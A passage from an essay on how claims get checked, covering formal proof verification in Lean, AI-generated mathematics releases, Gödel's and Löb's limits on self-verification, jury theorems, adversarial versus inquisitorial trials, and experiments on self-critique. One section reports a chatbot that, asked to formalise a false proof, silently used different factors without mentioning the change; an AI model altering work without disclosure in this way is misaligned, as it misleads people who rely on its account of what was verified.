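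That comparison is necessary because the kernel checks only the formal statement. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives an example involving the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which is about whether certain spaces that resemble a sphere really are spheres. The formal version left out the standard condition that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. It therefore covered spaces that nobody had meant to include, and someone proved in Lean that the statement was false as written. The kernel checked that proof correctly, but the formal statement was not the conjecture people had meant to write.

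Such mistakes are fairly common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes a team that translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then looked for discrepancies at the team's request and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In 7 other cases, the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. A larger public collection of formal conjectures had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had received 511 such corrections. The AI auditors had nothing to gain from finding a mistake, so these results support a second check that is prone to different errors more than they support an opponent.

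Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI system Claude. According to Liu, he released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. No referee could read all of that, but a reader who trusts the kernel only has to study the statement and the definitions it uses. An opponent may still be useful, because someone who wants the theorem to fail has a reason to look for a missing condition.

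A Lean proof also does not establish that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the simple claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code ran might conclude that the original argument was sound.

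Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the code uses five, so the code proves something weaker at that point. The team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Even if they did, a mathematician who wants to build on the stronger estimate has only the written argument to rely on.

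### Can a reasoner vouch for itself?

A reader who relies on the kernel also relies on its rules, and it is natural to ask whether those rules could be used to show that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) rules this out for a large class of systems. In modern terms, let *T* be a formal theory with these properties:

- a computer program can list its axioms
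- it includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers (the usual Peano axioms are more than enough)
- it is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms

The theory *T* does not prove Con(*T*), the standard arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of *T*. The word "standard" matters because *T* does prove some unusual sentences that are true under the same conditions as Con(*T*).

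A theory stronger than *T* may prove that *T* is consistent, but the stronger theory needs its own justification. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936 using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. In *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a strengthened version of ordinary set theory is.

Martin Löb proved a related result in 1955 that comes closer to self-checking. If *T* proves "if this claim has a proof in *T*, then it is true", then *T* also proves the claim itself. So a theory can prove that its own proofs of a claim are reliable only when it can prove the claim anyway, which means that a consistent theory cannot prove that all its proofs are reliable.

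None of this casts doubt on any particular theorem. Peano arithmetic proves that there are infinitely many primes, and a reader can check the proof step by step without first proving that arithmetic is consistent. Even a proof of Con(*T*) inside *T* would give little reason to believe that *T* is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(*T*). Gödel's theorem is no argument for debate either. Two opponents who both reason within *T* can derive only theorems of *T*, so they cannot derive Con(*T*) any more than one reasoner can.

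The philosopher William Alston described a similar problem for human faculties in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Someone might try to show that their eyesight is reliable by listing many occasions on which they saw something and it was really there. But they know it was there only from looking. Jonathan Vogel later gave a sharper example, in which a driver sees that her fuel gauge reads full, concludes from this that the tank is full, and counts the reading as a success. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is accurate.

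Alston points out that such an argument is not circular in the usual sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises. He thinks it can justify belief in the conclusion if the faculty is in fact reliable. But the same kind of argument can also support an unreliable source. A fortune-teller, for example, could consult a crystal ball to confirm its past predictions. So the argument is useless to anyone who does not yet know whether to trust the source.

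Here too, the result concerns a faculty as a whole. Someone can know there is a cup on the table by looking, without first showing that their eyesight is reliable. If they needed such a proof every time, an opponent could not help them, because they would first have to prove that they could reliably hear, remember and assess what the opponent said. A faculty can also fail its own test. If a person remembers being in two cities at noon on the same day, at least one memory is wrong. Self-tests can therefore expose an unreliable source, but passing proves little if a consistently wrong source, such as the program that always multiplied by 8, would also pass.

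### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an attempt at roughly 4,000 problems, and that the typical result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, one manuscript contains a claimed method for multiplying very large matrices that lowers the exponent in the running time from the previous record of about 2.37 to 2.25, compared with 3 for the school method. Checking a product with Freivalds' test would still take less computation, because its exponent is 2.

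Many of the results come with Lean proofs. The rest depend on written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. About 42% of the main results are formalised, according to the repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while Liu says that about half of the results were unverified at release. Outsiders mainly have to check the statements of the results with Lean proofs, but for the rest they have to check the arguments as well.

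OpenAI withdrew the first three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions among the changes.

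Reports conflict on who found the sign error. OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. If OpenAI is right, its self-check worked, though only after publication. If outsiders found the error, they took about a day to find a mistake that OpenAI's checks had missed.

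OpenAI had already misjudged a proof earlier in 2026, when its model attempted First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians had taken from their current research. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the company first thought one of the attempts was likely correct, but reassessed it after experts and other readers criticized it.

A more systematic check of the October release had worse results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system in which one agent proposes errors and another validates them. Its developers ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven, which human experts confirmed. The developers have an interest in their tool's success, and eleven prominent papers are not a random sample, so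 this gives no error rate for the whole release. A real mistake in a proof can also be repairable. Even so, OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes, which is a serious reason not to rely on them to check their own written proofs.

Human readers have made slower progress. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field, considered only seven relevant and found only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, quoted the number theorist Dongryul Kim on a manuscript that offers a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He said the result had simplified his own work, but nobody had yet verified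 the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

Thezvi draws a more optimistic conclusion from the small number of withdrawals. Many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so they would have found many more by now if the model's checking were poor. This argument again relies on Mill's standing invitation to prove a claim wrong, which is hard to take up when even experts cannot follow a manuscript.

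## The view that independent evidence matters more than opposition

People who put independent evidence first think that wanting a claim to fail is useful only to someone who has, or can get, evidence about whether it does. A mathematician who cannot follow a manuscript, for example, is unlikely to find its mistakes, however much they want to. On this view, a judge mainly needs information that would probably look different if the claim were false, from a source that does not repeat the reasoner's own mistakes. This information may come from an opponent, a friendly colleague, a second measurement or an official with no stake in the answer.

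### Judges who never argue

The simplest mathematical support for this view is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns an odd number of judges voting on a question with two possible answers. If each judge has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of judges and approaches 1.

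For three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

So a majority of three judges is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. None of the judges argues or wants a particular answer to win. Accuracy improves only because the other judges often outvote one who is wrong.

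If the three judges are always wrong about the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one judge alone. A secret ballot does not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who have never influenced each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room.

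For example, suppose all the judges rely on one witness, who misleads them in 20% of cases. Each judge is right 80% of the time when the witness is reliable and 30% of the time when the witness is misleading, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is now right only 76% of the time. When the witness is misleading, the majority is right 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge. A very large group is almost always right when the witness is reliable and almost always wrong otherwise, so its overall accuracy approaches 80% instead of 100%, and a thousand judges do slightly worse than eleven.

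Dietrich and List argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that jurors in arguably every courtroom, and members of many expert panels, share the same evidence. Jurors' votes depend on that evidence and not directly on what happened, so extra jurors can help interpret the evidence but cannot correct it. If the only witness is misleading, a second witness would help more than a thirteenth juror. Votes among copies of one language model have the same problem.

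Independent evidence can be worth having even when its source is somewhat biased. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) find that a leader faces a trade-off between an adviser with similar aims, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser with independent or more precise information. An adviser who wants the same things and has read the same briefing may have nothing to add. A more biased adviser may know something new, but the leader then has to allow for the bias.

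### Tullock's case for a neutral investigator

Lawyers and economists have long argued over whether trials need opponents. In an adversarial trial, typical of English-speaking countries, each side gathers its own evidence and presents it to a judge or jury. In an inquisitorial trial, typical of continental Europe, a judge does most of the investigating. The American economist Gordon Tullock preferred the inquisitorial trial. Zywicki sets out Tullock's reasons, and the replies to them, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*.

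Tullock's main argument compares the share of resources that goes towards the right result in each kind of trial. Suppose that in an adversarial trial each side contributes 45% of the resources and the government contributes 10%. Only one side deserves to win, so its share and the government's, 55% in total, go towards the right result and the other 45% goes towards the wrong one. In an inquisitorial trial the government might contribute 90% and each side 5%, so 95% goes towards the right result. Tullock concluded that the inquisitorial court would normally be more accurate.

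He also thought it would be cheaper. A litigant who hires a better expert gains exactly as much as the opponent loses, so the opponent hires one too, and neither gains an advantage. Neither pays for the jurors' time or for most of the court's costs. An investigating judge, by contrast, has to sit through every witness and so has a reason to call only the useful ones.

A standard model of such contests separates the claim about waste from the claim about accuracy. Two parties fight over a prize worth *V*, and each chooses how much to spend. Because the evidence favours the deserving party, every pound it spends counts for four times as much as a pound from the other side. If the deserving party spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the deserving party wins with probability

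4*x* / (4*x* + *y*).

When each party spends the amount that is best for it given what the other spends, both spend 0.16*V*. The deserving party wins 80% of the time, and it would have won just as often if both had spent a tenth as much. So nearly all of the spending is wasted, but it does not make the verdict less accurate. In *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, Parisi (2002) uses a similar contest model to compare spending under the two systems.

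Tullock's figures were illustrations, and he admitted that his belief in the greater accuracy of European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistical knowledge. He also calculated as if the share of effort that goes towards the truth determined the chance of finding it. But a party who is in the wrong can usefully expose a bad argument on the other side, and an honest investigator can spend a whole budget on the wrong theory.

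Zywicki describes two main replies from defenders of adversarial trials. The first is that judges may be biased. A judge who has seen most defendants found guilty may come to expect guilt in the next case, and an investigating judge decides both what evidence to look for and what to make of it. This is close to Fuller's worry about conclusions that form too early. The second is that judges have less reason to keep looking for evidence than lawyers whose living depends on winning cases. A judge who stops early saves their own time, while the parties suffer from any mistake. This is hard for others to notice, because a court of appeal cannot easily see evidence that nobody looked for. The evidence that lawyers offer, by contrast, goes on record even if the judge excludes it.

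Zywicki accepts these as serious points but thinks that adversarial trials almost certainly cost more, so their defenders should have to show that the extra expense improves accuracy. He doubts that they have, because more facts help only if they would change the verdict, and the most important ones usually come out early whoever is investigating.

Even the claim about cost depends on how one sets up the comparison. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find in their model that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate, so a poor defendant may get too little justice. A state that pays for the whole investigation can avoid this.

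### Facts that a party can hide but not forge

Tullock assumed that the undeserving side spends its money on hiding the truth. How much harm this does depends on what that side can hide or falsify without being caught. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the case where parties can withhold information but the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

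Suppose a company has tested a heater four times, and a judge wants to know how many tests the heater failed. The company can withhold results but cannot forge them, and it wants the number of failures to look as low as possible. A judge who knows all this, including the number of tests, can count every missing result as a failure. If the heater failed once, the company will then show all three passes, because the judge would count a hidden pass as another failure. The judge correctly concludes that the heater failed once, without needing an opponent to challenge the company.

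A more trusting judge counts only the results that the parties show. A company whose heater failed three tests and passed one can show only the pass and appear to have a perfect record. An injured customer who has the same four results will show the three failures, so the judge sees all four. But a shop that sells the heater has the same reason as the company to show only the pass, and a customer who has never seen the results cannot reveal the failures either.

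Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions in a more general model. Competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and reasons strategically. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, but it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An opponent is therefore most useful to a naive decision-maker, and only if the opponent has access to the facts.

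The sceptical judge in this example knew that the company had the missing results, but in many disputes a party may be silent because it has nothing to show. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears both parties. He assumes that the arbitrator's own information is as good, on average, as the parties' information. The adversarial procedure still does strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide which party has to prove its case.

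A simplified example shows where the advantage comes from. A builder and a client disagree about whether the builder finished on time, and each is equally likely to be right. The builder keeps good records, so when he is right he can prove it 90% of the time. When the client is right, she can prove it only 30% of the time. Neither can forge evidence. The arbitrator rules for the client unless the builder proves his case. This is correct every time the client is right and 90% of the time when the builder is right, or 95% of the time overall. Suppose instead that the arbitrator investigates alone, finds proof 60% of the time (the average of 90% and 30%), and guesses otherwise. The arbitrator is then right only 80% of the time.

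This works even if the client says nothing, because the benefit comes from the builder's records and the rule that the builder's silence counts against him, not from any argument between the two. But the arbitrator has to know who keeps the better records. If the burden of proof is on the client instead, accuracy drops to 65%, well below what the arbitrator would achieve alone.

In this example, better records help only if they belong to the party who has to prove its case. Raising the builder's figure from 90% to 100% would add five percentage points to the arbitrator's accuracy, while raising the client's from 30% to 40% would add nothing. A related result in the working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), is that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, but improving the arbitrator's does not.

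Even when both parties show only what helps them, a judge can learn from how favourable each side's best evidence is. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial court that compares the most favourable evidence from each party and a neutral court that averages a sample. They find that neither court dominates the other.

House valuations roughly illustrate why. Suppose ten surveyors value a house. The seller shows the court the highest figure, the buyer shows the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint, whereas a neutral investigator would average all ten. If the valuations are spread evenly within £10,000 of the true price, the typical error (the standard deviation) is about £1,230 for the midpoint and £1,830 for the average, so the court does better than the investigator. But if the valuations follow a bell curve with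 the same overall spread, the midpoint's typical error rises to about £2,490, while the average is no less accurate than before. Extreme valuations are therefore useful when there is a firm limit to how wrong a surveyor can be, but misleading when an occasional surveyor is wildly wrong.

### Paying someone to look on both sides

In these examples the evidence already exists or arrives by chance. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will make the effort to find evidence. Their answer is the strongest economic argument for two opposed advocates, and it does not assume that a neutral investigator is biased or lazy.

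A numerical example illustrates their argument. A ministry can expand a port, shrink it or leave it alone, and it can look for evidence for expanding and evidence for shrinking. Each search costs the searcher £1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other search. If the ministry gets evidence for only one change, it makes that change. If it gets evidence for both or neither, it leaves the port alone. The ministry cannot observe effort and can tie pay only to its final decision.

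1. The ministry hires one investigator to search on both sides and pays a bonus if the port changes.
2. An investigator who searches on one side only has a 40% chance of the bonus.
3. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because if both searches succeed, the two findings cancel out and the port stays as it is.
4. The second search therefore adds 8 percentage points and costs £1,000, so the bonus has to be at least £12,500. The ministry expects to pay 48% of that, or £6,000.
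5. Now the ministry hires two advocates instead, one for expanding and one for shrinking, and each gets a bonus only if the port changes in their direction.
6. An advocate who searches wins if their search succeeds and the other one fails, which happens 24% of the time. An advocate who does not search never wins. A bonus of about £4,170 is enough, and the ministry expects to pay about £2,000 in total.

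If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus of this kind will get a single investigator to search on both sides, because the second search no longer makes a change more likely. Paying for the status quo instead would be worse, since the investigator could earn the money by doing nothing. A neutral investigator who has found evidence for one side gains little or nothing by finding evidence for the other, while an advocate for that other side gains a great deal by finding it.

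The argument assumes that pay depends on the ministry's decision. If the ministry can instead recognise evidence and pay £2,500 for each piece, a single investigator has enough reason to search on both sides, and the expected cost is again £2,000. Advocates then have no advantage in this example, though they may still have one for other reasons. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward information and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, presumably because someone who already cares about the outcome will do part of the work for its own sake. But an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a strong reason to hide it, and the ministry will never learn of it if the opponent's search fails.

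### Trials in the laboratory

These models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way, and psychologists began to test this in the early 1970s. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind gave some of the people deciding a case an expectation about the verdict in advance. Either two opposed advocates or one neutral presenter then presented the evidence. The expectation influenced the verdict less when opposed advocates presented the evidence. This supports the claim that an opponent can counteract a bias the judge already has. It does not directly test Fuller's worry, because the people deciding the case received the evidence from others instead of investigating and forming a theory as they went along.

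The same researchers then studied how lawyers search for evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern stabbing, where the only issue was self-defence. Half of the students worked for one party and were told that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured the student's side. For some of the neutral students, who had no side, the percentage was the share of facts that helped one of the parties.

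Averaged over the different kinds of opponent, the students bought these numbers of facts:

| Share of favourable facts | Partisan lawyers | Neutral lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Partisans searched harder only when the facts were going against them, which is when a neutral investigator might be tempted to stop. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's account fairly well, though each average comes from only 16 to 20 students, and buying facts for points is a very simple kind of investigation.

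The partisans were also far more selective in what they passed on. On an index where 0 means a faithful sample of the facts found and 1 means the greatest possible slant, the partisan groups averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 and the neutral groups between 0.01 and 0.15. Two opposing partisans do not simply cancel each other out, because the weaker side's extra effort makes a lopsided case look closer than it is. When both lawyers were partisan, the one with 25% favourable facts bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable, while the one with 75% bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each had passed on only the favourable facts, about 35% of what the judge heard would have supported the weaker side, compared with 25% of the facts in the case. A judge who knows this can allow for it, like the sceptical judge with the heater tests.

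In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested how well the two procedures reveal a fact that one party wants to hide. The inquisitorial procedure did better when the other party had no hint of the fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some related information. This is probably because an opponent with a motive to expose the fact still needs a clue to know what to ask.

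Zywicki, by contrast, says adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information, and cites Lind and colleagues. But the law students in that study bought their facts from the experimenters, so no rival was trying to hide anything from them. The experiment by Block and colleagues is more relevant here, and it supports the view that what an opponent knows matters more than their opposition.

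Later research found that taking sides also affects the evidence itself. Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird reported in *Adversary Social Roles* (1983) that witnesses to the same incident slanted their testimony towards the side that had called them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, even though they used standard scoring methods. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on the psychology of legal roles, argues more generally that people in an adversarial role come to read the evidence in a way that suits their side.

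This counts against the simple defence of opposition that advocates may be biased but the facts they bring are sound. An expert who has unconsciously changed a score is not hiding anything, so cross-examination may not reveal the change. A judge may do better with two such experts than with one, but would do better still with an assessment from someone who does not know which side is paying.

### A reason to look

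A neutral assessor of this kind still needs a reason to do the work well. People who put evidence ahead of opposition therefore have to concede that someone must want to find the evidence against a claim, or at least gain something by finding it. The neutral law students were honest, but they searched less than the partisans did when contrary facts were hardest to find.

Rivalry is only one reason to look for contrary evidence. An employer can also pay for it, as some software companies do when they reward outsiders who report security flaws. This works only if the employer can recognise a real flaw. Otherwise the employer may pay for false alarms, or refuse to pay for real flaws because they are unwelcome. A burden of proof can also encourage people to gather evidence, because a builder who loses whenever he has no records will take care to keep them.

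Someone working alone has only their own doubts to give them a reason to check a claim. Popper's Crusoe, for example, would have had no reason to build a device to check his timing until he suspected it himself.

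## How well people find the faults in their own arguments

Crusoe could correct his timing only after something made him suspect it was wrong. Psychologists have tried to create that suspicion in people reasoning alone by disguising their own arguments as a stranger's, telling them to assume they were wrong, and making them argue for a side they had not chosen. Several of these methods help, though usually less than a second person does.

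### One's own argument, disguised

The argumentative theory of reasoning predicts that people judge an argument less critically because it is their own. Testing this requires the same person to judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to arrange this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave five short logic problems to 237 Americans recruited online. In a typical problem of this kind, a shop sells apples among other things, none of the apples are organic, and the participant must work out what follows about the fruit in the shop. The correct answer is only that some of the fruit is not organic. The shop may also sell organic pears, so the tempting answer, that none of the fruit is organic, does not follow.

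The experiment went like this:

1. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reason.
2. The experimenters showed them the problems again. Each came with a reminder of the participant's own answer and with a different answer and reason, supposedly from another participant. People could now change their minds.
3. On the fourth problem the reminder was false. It gave the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right. The "other participant's" answer and reason were really the participant's own.
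4. At the end the experimenters described the trick and asked who had noticed it.

About half of the participants (53%) said they had noticed that the argument presented as someone else's was their own, and the main analysis leaves them out. The others rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart.

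The share of right answers on the disguised problem rose from 41% to 62%, but the design accounts for part of this gain. The experimenters had planted the right answer for anyone who had been wrong, so these people only needed to reject their own argument to end up with it. If people had rejected 56% of the arguments regardless of quality, the share would still have risen to about 51%.

People might also do better because they are seeing a problem for the second time. In another experiment, with 174 people, Trouche and colleagues asked for a quick answer, then for a reason, with a chance to change the answer. Of the 86 participants in the main analysis, 19 changed their answer to the key problem while writing their reason. Participants abandoned right answers (24%) about as often as wrong ones (20%). When the researchers presented participants' own arguments to them as a stranger's, the same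 people rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems, so some of the rest may not have been paying attention. This is a serious limitation when half the sample drops out. Inattention alone would not explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, but it makes the result hard to extend to someone who cares about their claim, such as a mathematician who has spent years on a proof and will not mistake it for a stranger's.

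### Four cards and a group

In Peter Wason's selection task, which dates from the 1960s, people have to look for evidence against a rule. They see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds. The correct choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it.

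In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 32 students who worked alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

A group has an advantage even without discussion, since it is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the problem. If 9% of people can solve it, a group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Both figures are well below the groups' 75% success rate, which suggests that some groups worked out an answer that no member had at the start. But the 9% represents only three of 32 students, so the true rate could be higher. If it were 20%, the chances would be 67% and 74%, and the discussion would only have had to spread an answer that a member already had.

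When one member of a group has the right answer, the others might recognise it from the argument, or they might follow whoever sounds surest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They had 42 students in Paris solve three arithmetic puzzles and then read another student's argument for an answer, printed and without any expressions of confidence. Students who had been wrong adopted the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it. Students who had been right never switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong answer.

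The same researchers gave 215 people online a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who made this mistake, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right answer. The more confident half changed their minds slightly more often (42%) than the less confident half (36%), though the difference could be chance. In a follow-up, the experimenters changed the question so that a similar argument no longer worked, and it persuaded only 1 of 26 people who had been right.

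Discussion helped more than a printed argument did. When students in Neuchâtel tried the same puzzle, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after talking in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had been right at the start, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer, including 4 in which that member was not the most confident. Three other groups reached the right answer even though every member had started out wrong. However, some students may have just gone along with their group, since only 31 of the 55 who ended up with the right answer could also solve two new versions alone.

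Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 151 ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 did, and groups often adopted the most confident child's answer even when it was wrong. All of these problems have answers that someone can demonstrate in a sentence or two. Groups may do much worse at recognising the better side of a policy dispute, where neither side can prove its case.

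Other studies differ on how much people need to argue. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. But in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, people working on Wason's task learned as much from competitive auctions as from discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) attribute the learning to pooled information and to feedback on what paid. Rival bidders have no reason to explain anything to each other, so this result fits the view that information from other people matters more than their objections.

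People who reason alone tend to underestimate how much discussion would help them. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, expected group discussion to help less with Wason's task than it does.

### Asking what the other result would have shown

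A person reasoning alone can still try to question their own view. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two instructions for doing this. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one suggesting that it does and one suggesting that it doesn't. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

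Lord and colleagues tested about 150 people in two experiments. In the first, people read one study that supported their view and one that opposed it. Those given no special instruction thought better of the study that agreed with them and came away with more extreme views. Telling people to be fair did little to prevent this, but asking them to consider the opposite largely prevented it. In the second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether someone had a particular personality, and considering the opposite again reduced their bias more than trying to be fair. Bias also fell when the materials brought the opposite possibility to mind without any instruction. Neither experiment had a second person raise objections, so we can't tell how much of an opponent's benefit people get from considering the opposite themselves.

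Someone told to be fair can look over the evidence and sincerely conclude that they have been fair, but the question about the opposite result gives them a specific comparison to make. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who dismisses an unwelcome study because it covered only one state has to ask whether they would have accepted a one-state study that supported their view.

Listing objections can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number someone has just mentioned, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Experts' estimates drifted less when they listed arguments against the number. Results for legal decisions are less encouraging. Zenker and colleagues (2016) asked people to give reasons for and against when assessing whether an eyewitness's earlier conviction made his testimony less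 credible. This reduced bias slightly among Swedish judges but increased it among lay judges.

Looking harder for objections can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, probably because they struggled to think of ten and took this as a sign that there were few alternatives. People who search for objections to their own theory risk the same mistake, because running out of objections feels the same whether the theory is sound or they lack imagination.

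### A second guess from the same person

Researchers can use numerical guesses to measure how much a second look helps. Averaging guesses from several people usually reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel out. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, tested whether the same happens within one person. In an online study, they asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess. About half gave it immediately and the rest three weeks later.

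Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. They estimated that an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. The delay presumably helps because people forget their first answer and how they reached it. Steegen and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found a benefit both immediately and after three weeks.

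An example with invented numbers illustrates what limits the gain. Suppose a person's guess has an expected squared error of 100. Half of it comes from a bias in all the person's guesses, such as an inflated idea of how many airports America has, and half from random variation.

- Averaging two guesses by the same person halves only the random part, which leaves 50 + 25 = 75.
- Averaging guesses by two people whose leans are independent halves both parts, which leaves 25 + 25 = 50.
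- Averaging a thousand guesses by the same person leaves just over 50.

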